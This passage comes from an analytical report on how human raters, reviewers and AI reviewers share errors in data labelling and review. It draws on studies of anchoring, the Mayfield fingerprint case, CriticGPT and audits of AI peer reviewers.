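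If all eight models contradict 7.1 per cent of labels and at most 64 per cent of those are plain mislabelling, such errors make up no more than about 4.6 per cent of the dataset. This rough ceiling is based on a sample of 40 contradicted labels and excludes mislabelling that at least one model agreed with.

Correcting errors that raters don't share still seems worthwhile. Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that all eight reward models contradicted and removed items where both answers were likely to be bad. A language model trained on the corrected data won or tied 77 per cent of 100 comparisons with one trained on the original labels. However, GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and it may share some of the reward models' preferences.

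### What share can be estimated

These results can't be combined into one percentage. Hosking and colleagues studied factual errors that raters had little time to check, and most of those errors were shared. Yeh and colleagues studied labels that fresh annotators rejected, and most of those were slips by one person. Assuming that a third of errors are shared probably understates the share for the first kind of work and greatly overstates it for the slips. The right figure for a whole project depends on how often its raters face each kind of item, and no large developer appears to have published that information.

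The programming test by Wen, Zhong and colleagues permits a more direct estimate of how far raters' errors overlap, because the full set of tests shows which programs really work. The evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with one another. If their errors had been independent once the truth was known, the correlation between two evaluators would have been

0.49 × 0.49 ≈ 0.24

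The rest of their agreement must come from something other than correctness. Allowing for the truth, the correlation between their errors is

(0.63 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.51

At about that level, by the earlier formula for effective votes, a third person adds very little. Part of the overlap probably comes from evaluators habitually relying on a few easy tests. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct. The estimate is rough because there were only ten evaluators. Also, if many of the programs came from the model trained on simple tests, they would have exposed this habit more than ordinary programs do.

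Someone without the full set of tests would know only that the evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another. Assuming independent errors, that person would take the square root and conclude that each evaluator's correlation with the truth was 0.79. The true figure was 0.49, and the estimate would be too high because it counts agreement caused by shared errors as accuracy.

The same thing happens with ordinary disagreement rates. Suppose two raters choose between two answers, some items mislead everyone, and each rater errs independently on the rest. In every row below, the two raters disagree on 18 per cent of items.

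| Items that mislead everyone | Error rate on the other items | Each rater's total error rate | Shared errors as a proportion of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 10% | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 13% | 30% | 66% |

A developer who sees only the raters' disagreement can't tell which row describes the project. Hiring more raters from the same pool doesn't solve this, because they will all agree on items that mislead everyone as well as on items that are easy for everyone. As with estimating a bias for JABER, the developer needs some answers from outside the pool, and here those answers must cover items on which the raters were unanimous.

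Most public datasets lack the information researchers need to look for likely causes of shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference data often includes the time of each judgement but does not reliably identify the rater, and usually lacks records of workload, breaks and what the rater had been reading beforehand. If everyone on a shift made the same mistakes because they had spent the morning labelling violent material, the dataset would show only that they agreed.

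## Whether reviewers are swayed by the label they check

A reviewer who sees a rater's label first may look for a reason to agree with it, find one and approve a mistake. This effect, called anchoring, can happen even when the two people don't share a habit that leads to the mistake. For example, one rater preferred an answer that suggested asking a dog what it wants for Christmas, though most people would have chosen the other answer. A reviewer shown that label may approve it because of anchoring. The reviewer's mistakes then depend on the rater's, even if the two would have made mistakes on different items when working separately. A shared blind spot would lead them to the same mistake even if they worked separately.

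Suppose a rater and a reviewer, working alone, would each choose the worse of two answers 20 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Now suppose the reviewer sees the rater's labels and simply adopts a random half of them.

| | Label hidden | Label visible and copied half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that the reviewer approves | 20% | 60% |
| Items on which rater and reviewer agree | 68% | 84% |
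| Chance that an approved label is right | 94% | 86% |
| Correlation between their errors | 0 | 0.5 |

The reviewer's verdicts are wrong 20 per cent of the time in both columns, so testing the reviewer's accuracy would not reveal the copying. The agreement rate would even suggest that quality had improved.

Hiding the label would remove this influence, but reviewers would still miss an error on an item that misleads everyone. Many items mislead only some of the pool. In the earlier example of an item that misleads 60 per cent of the pool, a reviewer who copied half the labels would catch 20 per cent of errors instead of 40. The catch rate would fall to the 5 per cent assumed in the earlier examples only if the reviewer copied seven labels out of eight.

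### Working separately and working in sequence

Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, compared the two arrangements directly. They asked 24 students to find every small solar panel in two aerial photographs of the Negev desert and trace its outline. Half of the students worked in teams of three whose members annotated separately. Their annotations were combined by majority vote, so a panel, or a pixel of its outline, counted if at least two members had marked it. The other half also worked in teams of three, but one student annotated the photographs, a second corrected the annotations and a third corrected them again, much like a rater, a reviewer and a meta-reviewer.

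The separate teams had higher precision, the proportion of markings that are right. The difference was 0.03 for finding panels, or about three more real panels in every 100 objects marked, and 0.12 for outlining them. The two kinds of team missed panels at about the same rate. Successive review seemed to recover more of each panel's area. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues call that gain significant, but their p-value is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither arrangement was significantly better on a score that combines precision with completeness.

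This evidence is weak because there were only four teams of each kind. The p-value for precision in finding panels was 0.048, but this was one of 30 comparisons reported together, and one or two of those would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. The answer key could also be wrong. An expert annotated the photographs, another annotator reviewed the work, and four more experts examined it until everyone agreed. If all of them overlooked a panel, a student who found it lost marks.

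Anchoring may also explain only part of the gap. Voting discards anything that just one person marked. If each of three students had an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a particular shadow for a panel, a majority would make the mistake only 2.8 per cent of the time. A reviewer, by contrast, has to notice the false marking and delete it. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues suggest that reviewers may hesitate to delete a colleague's markings or may add doubtful ones to justify their role. Only the hesitation would be anchoring, and they didn't test either explanation.

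The missed panels look more like shared errors. Three people who each missed a different 10 per cent would have outvoted most of one another's misses, but teams did not find significantly more panels than individuals did. Some panels were in shade or barely stood out from the ground, and hiding a colleague's work doesn't make those easier to see.

An older experiment better isolates the effect of seeing an existing answer. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) worked with five students who had trained for two months and then spent five months annotating the grammar of English sentences. For each word, the annotator marks its part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. Programs called parsers can do the same, and many projects have people correct a parser's output instead of annotating from scratch.

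For each of 360 sentences, Berzak and colleagues randomly assigned the students to five roles. One student annotated the sentence from scratch, and a second reviewed that annotation. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. The reviewers did not know the source of the work they were checking. The students' work produced three answer keys for the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of words on which each parser matched each key. A word counted as a match only if the parser and the key agreed on both the word it depends on and the relation between the two.

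| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4 | 87.9 |

Each parser gained 6 or 7 points on the key that people made by correcting its own output, and 2 or 3 points on the key made from its rival's output, because the parsers share some tendencies. Each would have scored about the same on all three keys if the visible answers had not influenced the people correcting them. A project that scored its raters by how often reviewers approved their labels could overestimate them in the same way.

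Reviewers changed Turbo's answer on 10.8 per cent of words, but the human annotation differed from it on 17.7 per cent. Seeing the answer therefore seems to have prevented about 39 per cent of the changes people would otherwise have made. The figure for RBG is 32 per cent.

Some of those changes might not have been improvements, so the fifth student ranked the disputed answers without knowing their source. Students in this role preferred the human-based key in 57 to 64 per cent of disagreements. When a reviewer had approved an answer that only one of the parsers gave, they preferred the human-based answer 74 to 85 per cent of the time. When both parsers had given the answer, this fell to between 52 and 58 per cent. Anchoring therefore did the most damage when the answer shown to the reviewer came from only one parser. However, the judges had trained with the annotators and would have missed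 any mistake that the whole group made.

The comparison was also unequal in effort, because two people worked on each sentence of the human-based key and only one worked on each sentence of the other keys.

### When reviewers let a wrong judgement stand

Planting errors is a more direct way to measure copying. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) studied professional translators who mark errors in machine translations of news articles. Marking errors is a form of review, so a translator who revises existing markings acts as a meta-reviewer. The existing markings came from the same translator, a colleague or an AI system, and the researchers did not tell the translators which.

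In one document for each of two language pairs, Riley and colleagues falsely marked one or two words as a severe error in places where none of the three original raters had objected to anything. They expected translators to keep almost none of these marks.

| | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82% | 71% |
| Changed but not deleted | 5% | 4% |
| Left unchanged, average | 13% | 25% |
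| Left unchanged, median translator | 9% | 14% |

Most translators removed most of the false markings, but a few often accepted them, including one who left 79 per cent unchanged. An average is therefore a poor summary of such a group, and the value of a second review depends heavily on the reviewer.

If no translator would have objected to those words unprompted, people adopted a judgement because it was already there 13 to 25 per cent of the time, on average. The grammar experiment suggests 32 to 39 per cent. Reviewers would have to copy seven times in eight to reduce a 40 per cent catch rate to 5 per cent. At 39 per cent copying, it would fall only to about 24 per cent. If reviewers catch as few as 5 per cent of shared errors, the more likely reason is that nearly everyone in the pool would make the same mistake without seeing a label. But these estimates come from professionals and well-trained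 students, and hurried raters could copy much more often.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested some conditions that might make people accept more of an AI's suggestions. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. The workers marked each figure correct or incorrect.

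Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more of the wrong suggestions than the other participants did, but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people readier to approve suggestions without making them less accurate overall. In a review chain, where most labels are right, fewer false objections could make up for some of the additional missed errors. The missed errors would still be harder to find later, because they would be marked as approved.

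Some participants saw three correct suggestions first, and others saw three wrong ones. Beck and colleagues had predicted that this would change how participants treated the next seven suggestions, but it didn't. This counts against the idea that a few good labels are enough to make a reviewer less careful, although a test with ten tables can't show what happens after months of checking a colleague who is nearly always right.

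A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference either. But among the participants who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. This is a correlation, so something else about these people may explain it.

The experiment showed everyone a suggestion, so it can't show how much the suggestions misled people. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that broke the reporting rules. Many of them probably hadn't understood the rules and would have broken them even without a suggestion.

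### What earlier work is worth

The argument for showing reviewers the earlier work is that it saves time and draws attention to faults. Riley and colleagues' translators did make use of it. When they revised a colleague's markings, they deleted 21 to 25 per cent and added new ones equal to 55 to 59 per cent of the original number. Even translators who revised their own markings added 30 to 41 per cent. If the additions were sound, the translators had overlooked many errors on the first pass that the same person could find on a second reading. Unlike a meta-reviewer who only checks objections, these translators reread the whole text.

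To test whether the additions were sound, Riley and colleagues compared separate groups of translators. After both groups had revised, their agreement about where the errors were rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese and from 0.32 to 0.39 for German, where 1 is perfect overlap. Nobody was in both groups, so translators were not simply copying the people they were compared with. But shared errors would also raise agreement. If most translators wrongly object to the same acceptable idiom, a second reading gives more of them the chance to do so.

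Translators also came closer to the revised human markings when they started from an AI system's markings than when they started from nothing, except in one comparison, which was a tie. They were slightly faster as well, taking 12 per cent less time for Chinese and 2 per cent less for German.

Other evidence for showing reviewers a label seems stronger. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students classify tweets about pandemic measures. Students who saw no suggestions matched the experts' labels 71 per cent of the time. Those who saw suggestions from a language model matched them 91 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent if the model kept learning from their answers. Students rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions overall.

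However, on the tweets used to measure accuracy, 94 to 97 per cent of the suggestions agreed with the experts, so a student who accepted every suggestion would have beaten the best group. The researchers had trained the model on the experts' labels and took the test tweets from the same expert-labelled set. On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68 per cent of the time. The result shows that people benefit from following very good suggestions, but not whether they notice bad ones.

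Agreement figures can't settle whether reviewers are swayed by the label they check. The practice of correcting automatic output goes back to a 1993 project by Marcus and colleagues. Annotators in that project agreed on 92.8 per cent of words when they labelled parts of speech from scratch and 96.5 per cent when they corrected a program's labels. But Berzak and colleagues point out that two people who start from the same output may agree more often just because each leaves much of it unchanged.

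The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a second review. A reviewer who relies on a label that is usually right will usually be right too, but their approval is then weaker evidence that the label is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels, a first-pass rater gets 120 wrong, and 54 are still wrong after one review. If a meta-reviewer with a rater's skill relabeled every item without considering the reviewed labels, the errors would rise back to about 120. Keeping all the reviewed labels would leave 54 errors.

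Independent judgement helps only if the project keeps both labels and has someone examine the items on which they differ. If the errors were independent, the labels would differ on about 160 of the 1,000 items, and examining those would be substantial extra work. This process would still miss most shared errors, because the two labels would agree.

### A fingerprint that several examiners matched

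Forensic laboratories have a similar system of checks, and one of its failures is unusually well documented. After the bombings of commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it abroad. The FBI Laboratory matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and the FBI arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went free the next day, and the FBI apologised. The US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, published the official inquiry as *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

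The *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* describes who looked at the print and in what circumstances. The table adds the court-appointed expert.

| Who looked | What they knew beforehand | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| First examiner | A computer search had ranked the print fourth among 20 candidates | Declared a match |
| Unit chief | The first examiner thought he had a match | Said the comparison looked good |
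| Official verifier | His task was to verify an identification | Confirmed it |
| Colleague who looked informally | The first examiner had made an identification and was proud of it | Noticed differences but ran out of time |
| Second unit chief | The written report named Mayfield | Checked only its form |
| Court's expert | The FBI had declared a match | Agreed |

Every examiner knew of some earlier result when judging the print. The first had only the computer's ranking, and everyone after him knew that someone at the FBI saw a match. The verifier, who had 35 years' experience, knew the first examiner's conclusion from being asked to verify an identification. The court's expert later recalled that after finding eight matching points, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

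Investigators disagreed about how much this mattered. A panel of seven fingerprint experts, which the FBI Laboratory convened soon after the error, concluded that knowing the first examiner's verdict had "tainted" the later examinations. It recommended blind verification, in which the verifier does not know the earlier conclusion. The Inspector General, who had more time and evidence, did not find enough evidence that the lack of independent verification had caused this error, but the *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* lists it as one of three factors that could contribute to future ones. The verifier declined an interview, and FBI policy did not require him to record which features he had relied on, so it is hard to know how far the earlier verdict swayed him.

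The inquiry gives more weight to the similarity of the prints, which might have led a blind verifier to the same mistake. As many as ten features of Mayfield's print were in nearly the same positions as features of Daoud's. The FBI's databases held the prints of more than 47 million people, and a search for the closest candidates is likely to turn up the ones easiest to mistake for a match.

The examiners also read details of Mayfield's clear print into the blurred one, and relied on five features that Daoud's finger turned out not to have. Here they were anchored by a piece of evidence instead of a colleague's verdict, so hiding the verdict would not have prevented this.

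Some people saw the problems even though they knew the verdict, and part of the failure was that their doubts led to no new examination. The colleague who looked informally and the unit chief were both worried about several differences. The colleague may have mentioned his concerns only in passing, and the unit chief accepted the first examiner's explanation of one difference. The laboratory also failed to re-examine the print after Spanish police sent a negative report on 13 April.

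### Designs that reduce anchoring

Hiding the first label from reviewers has the best support. Reviewers can't be swayed by a label they haven't seen, and the solar-panel and grammar experiments both favour separate work, though not decisively. Neither experiment involved preference labels, however, and no published experiment appears to have compared reviewers who saw a preference label with reviewers who didn't while keeping everything else the same. Yang and colleagues' formal comparison assumes that bias affects fresh labels less than inspections, so that assumption remains unproven for human raters.

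As a compromise, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the label and the rater's reasons. This preserves an independent judgement, and a reviewer who has overlooked the boiling point can still learn of it from the rater's note. The Mayfield case offers some indirect support. The first examiner had marked seven features of the blurred print for the computer search before he saw any candidates, and none of the five non-existent features was among them. A written record made in advance can therefore show which observations came later. But this is a single case rather than a trial of the method, and reviewers who have committed to an answer may be slow to change it.

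Projects that keep the label visible can make approval take as much effort as correction. *Project Kaleidoscope* does this by having reviewers choose a label themselves. Results from Beck, Eckman and colleagues suggest that the balance of effort affects how often people approve, but their study varied only the effort of rejecting. Berzak and colleagues made reviewers delete a mark beside every word before approving the analysis, and still found strong anchoring.

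Hiding who produced a label doesn't seem to be enough by itself to keep the label from swaying reviewers. Neither the grammar reviewers nor the translators knew whose work they were checking, and both groups still adopted some of its mistakes. Hiding the source could help where junior reviewers defer to senior ones, or where people trust or distrust a label because it comes from an AI system, but these experiments didn't test that.

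Planting errors doesn't reduce anchoring directly, but it can show who copies most, such as the translator who left 79 per cent of the false markings in place. Moving a few such people to other work might reduce anchoring more than redesigning the task for everyone. The test is less useful for finding blind spots, because an attentive person would usually recognise a randomly placed error.

Berzak and colleagues propose a way to keep much of the time saving. Two or more parsers analyse each sentence, and people review the analyses that match and label the rest from scratch. The judges' preferences suggest that this would avoid most of the damage, but Berzak and colleagues did not test it. In a rating project, the equivalent would be to collect two separate labels for each item and show reviewers only the ones that match. That would work well for slips but not for shared errors, because reviewers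 would be shown a wrong label that two people had chosen.

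## Whether AI reviewers miss different things

Hiding a rater's label from a reviewer doesn't help if the reviewer would make the same mistake without seeing it. An AI reviewer might help, because a language model doesn't rush to earn a bonus and may draw on facts that the raters don't know. But it may also be biased toward long, tidy answers, as the raters are, and models from different companies may make the same mistakes as one another.

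### OpenAI's critic

OpenAI had already found that people notice more flaws in summaries when they read a model's critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to the company's own training data. They trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that quotes passages from an answer and comments on what is wrong with them.

Most of the training data came from subtle bugs that contractors added to programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on each program and looked for bugs that it missed at least once in three tries. The same contractors then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to score well on the reward model.

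Contractors who plant a bug in a program can tell which critique found it. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when the programs were unaltered, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

For comparison, contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters from the same pool preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63 per cent of the time.

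This result is weak evidence about shared errors. The naturally occurring bugs were ones that a ChatGPT rater had already caught, so the test left out every bug that all raters overlook. CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. More thorough human reviews might have closed part of the gap.

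A more relevant test used training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not programs. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique in view. In 24 per cent of those cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Contractors found hundreds of errors this way. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6 per cent of the time.

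The two percentages have different bases, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out. If CriticGPT had objected to a quarter of all the answers, both methods would have found the same number of errors, though CriticGPT would still have saved three quarters of the rereading. Some contractors may also have accepted a false objection because it was in front of them.

CriticGPT reported invented or trivial bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques reported fewer of these bugs than CriticGPT alone, and their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they mainly filtered objections, which is the job DeepSeek gave its meta-verifier.

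Critiques gave no significant help when the errors were hard for both people and the model to find. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. An early version of the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the wrong solutions.

### Human and AI reviews of scientific papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists judge reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' own reviewers and some from three AI models. They decided whether each criticism was correct, how much it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

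| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper's best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Each paper's weakest human reviewer | 79% | 36% |

The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine. This limit may have improved the models' results in the last column, because the criticisms of a reviewer who lists only the main problems will seem more significant on average.

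No human reviewer had raised about 26 per cent of the models' criticisms, and 82 per cent of those were correct. The scientists praised the models for checking statistics, reading submitted code and comparing one section of a paper with another. GPT-5.2 found that a formula in one paper's text was ambiguous and that the code allowed for two versions of it. The scientist who judged this criticism was impressed, and said that reading the code regularly would take too much time. So some of what AI reviewers add is work that people could do but usually skip.

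All three models together also raised only 46 per cent of the human reviewers' points, though the limit of five criticisms accounts for some of the gap. Their most common fault was ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce the analysis, but CERN normally keeps such details internal. Models also criticised papers for lacking things they contained. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality study had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction in several lines and an equation.

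The three models' reviews resembled one another more than the human reviews did. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another, 21 per cent of the pairs from two models made the same point, compared with about 3 per cent of the pairs from two people. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the human reviews made about nine points each and the AI reviews about four, and longer lists produce more pairs that don't match. But two typical AI reviews still had more matching pairs than two human reviews.

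The study also tried models as meta-reviewers. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on whether a criticism was correct in 88 per cent of cases, while two scientists agreed with each other in 86 per cent. However, the scientists' kappa was only 0.28. If both scientists accepted criticisms at the same rate, these figures imply that the rate was about 89 per cent, so a model that approved every criticism would have agreed with them about as often as Claude did.

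### Faults that no reviewer reports

The scientists judged only criticisms that a reviewer had made, so their verdicts can't show what every reviewer missed. Suppose a paper has 20 faults. The human reviewers report 8 and the AI reviewers report 7, 4 of which the humans also reported, so together they report 11. The scientists confirm all 11, but they would give the same scores whether the paper had 9 more faults or none.

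The overlap between the two lists gives only a partial answer. The AI reviewers found 4 of the 8 faults that people found, which suggests that they find about half of all faults. They found 7 in total, so there would be about 14 faults. This method assumes that the AI reviewers are equally likely to find a fault whether or not people found it. If neither people nor models can find 6 of the 20 faults, those 6 never appear on either list, and the estimate stays at 14.

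Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, avoided this problem by using AI models to insert 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors included wrong figures, faulty equations, contradictions, and citations that misreported the cited paper. They tested twelve AI systems, and the table shows how many of the errors some of these systems found.

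| System | Found in astrophysics | Found in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, which combines several models and tools | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |

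Most systems had false-objection rates below 10 per cent on unaltered copies of the papers. Their objections to the papers' mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30 per cent of these objections were false for astrophysics papers and 67 per cent for machine learning papers.

Two systems with similar detection rates may find different errors. Zubeldia and colleagues compared six systems on the astrophysics papers and found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.54 between the sets of errors they detected. They call the reviewers "heterogeneous", but by the formula for effective votes, six systems would be equivalent to only 3 independent ones if every pair correlated at 0.2, and to 1.6 if every pair correlated at 0.54.

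Skepthical's and Claude Code's misses had a correlation of 0.27. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 11 per cent of the planted errors, but at 0.27 both miss about 17 per cent. Claude Code would therefore catch about 41 per cent of the errors that Skepthical missed, compared with 61 per cent of all planted errors. Adding it as a second reviewer would still be a substantial gain.

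Sharing a prompt may make systems more alike. Claude Code and a group of single models, all working from the same detailed instructions, had a correlation of 0.48. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the group included the model that runs Claude Code, and Skepthical followed the same instructions but had a correlation of only 0.27 with Claude Code.

No people reviewed these papers for comparison, so the audit shows to what extent AI reviewers miss the same errors, but not whether people would have caught them.

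### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

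Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two models could choose the same one more often than chance even if they had nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs still failed together more often than expected on average, though the amount varied widely. In four example pairs on hard science questions, the two models gave the same wrong answer in 2 to 47 per cent of the cases where at least one was wrong.

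AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human figures come from earlier research, and surprising events push all forecasters' errors in the same direction, so the correlations may not be fully comparable.

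*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* provides evidence that AI judges share a bias that most people don't have. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When all nine were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct answer on only 16.5 per cent of items. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so a human reviewer would often have caught these mistakes, but the key can't reveal errors that most people make.

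Labelling preferences is the task closest to the work of a rating project. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with known labels. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Weaker, openly available models were right 66 per cent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of leading models.

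These averages give a rough idea of what a second AI reviewer would add. Suppose a leading model judges 1,000 pairs and gets 80 wrong, and a second model then judges the same pairs independently.

| Second model | Errors it objects to, out of 80 | Correct choices it objects to, out of 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 74 | 74 |
| Equally accurate, correlation of 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
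| Weaker, correlation of 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The weaker model catches more of the errors than a second leading model would, but it also objects to a third of the correct choices. Only about 13 per cent of its objections are correct, so someone would have to check many false ones. A reviewer that makes independent errors is useful only if it is also accurate enough for its objections to be worth checking.

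Combining weaker and leading models in a vote has a similar drawback. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok.

### How human and AI errors become linked

Like a reward model, an AI critic trained on human ratings can learn the raters' tastes. If raters prefer critiques that praise a thorough answer, the critic will tend to praise the half-page answer about boiling points. Planted errors partly protect against this, because raters know what a good critique should mention. But CriticGPT's raters came from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers, and they also ranked critiques on overall quality, which leaves room for their own tastes. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics can introduce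 new consistent biases while removing old ones.

Human ratings may not explain why models share errors. Hossain and colleagues further trained small models with a method used for preference optimisation, and the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The experiment didn't measure whether those errors became more like people's.

AI can also influence human ratings when raters use chatbots. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and copies its choice is submitting an AI label as their own. If the same model then reviews that label, it will probably make the same judgement. Precautions such as NVIDIA's ban on chatbots show that some projects take this risk seriously, but they don't show how many raters use chatbots. Chatbot use can be detectable in pasted text, but not from a choice between A and B alone.

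An invented example shows why the number matters. Raters working alone get 20 per cent of labels wrong, a chatbot gets 8 per cent wrong, and raters copy the chatbot's choice for 30 per cent of labels. The AI reviewer is also wrong 8 per cent of the time, independently of the human raters, and someone always settles its objections correctly.

| Labels out of 1,000 | Wrong at first | Still wrong after AI review |
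|---|---|---|
| No raters use the chatbot | 200 | 16 |
| 30% copied, reviewer is another leading model | 164 | 25 |
| 30% copied, reviewer is the same model | 164 | 35 |

Using the chatbot makes the first-pass labels more accurate but leaves more errors after review, because the AI reviewer is worse at catching an AI model's mistakes than a person's. Someone who checked only first-pass accuracy would think the chatbot had helped. The middle row assumes a correlation of 0.56 between the two models' errors.

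### When an AI reviewer adds evidence

An AI reviewer is most useful when it checks a label against something that the raters didn't consult. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Code had the same tools under two prompts. With a one-sentence request for a review, it ran no substantial calculations and found 29 per cent of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 longer programs to check the papers and found 61 per cent. It could also have looked up cited papers but never did, and it found 27 per cent of the false citations in astrophysics. Skepthical, which had to retrieve cited papers, found 47 per cent.

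An AI reviewer that calculates or looks up the boiling point at 3,000 metres could catch the error in the label, even if it had learned the raters' preference for long answers. One that only compares the two answers might judge B more thorough and approve the label, as the three people did. Sometimes the reviewer's own knowledge can replace a source. In machine learning, where the models seem more familiar with the literature, Skepthical's compulsory retrieval gave it no clear advantage in finding false citations.

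As with human reviewers, a model's objections are easier to check than its approvals. Even Skepthical missed 29 per cent of the planted errors in astrophysics. If one leading model made a mistake, a second would often approve it. A model's approval adds the least evidence when the same model wrote the answer, advised the rater or did the first review.

Using AI reviewers from several companies doesn't guarantee that they will miss different errors. Tieman and Markou found that the excess of shared failures was about half as large when models' ordinary writing had the fewest patterns in common as when it had the most. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers didn't predict this excess. The association with writing patterns was modest, so a project would do better to measure which errors each model catches among labels that human reviewers have already approved.

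## What an independent check would require

To catch a shared error, a check must be likely to give a different verdict on a label with that error than on a correct one. In the earlier example, reviewers approved 98 per cent of correct labels and 95 per cent of labels with a shared error, so their approval divided the odds of a shared error by only 1.03. If someone who looks up the boiling point also approves 98 per cent of correct labels, but only 5 per cent of labels that rest on the wrong temperature, that person's approval divides the odds by nearly 20.

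The verdict of an independent check has to depend on something other than the habit that produced the error. Otherwise, as Yang and colleagues proved, more checks may never separate a correct label from a shared mistake. The checker can come from the same pool of raters. A rater who prefers long answers will still read about 90 °C on a thermometer in water boiling at 3,000 metres, while a physicist who answers from memory may get the temperature wrong.

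### Running a program

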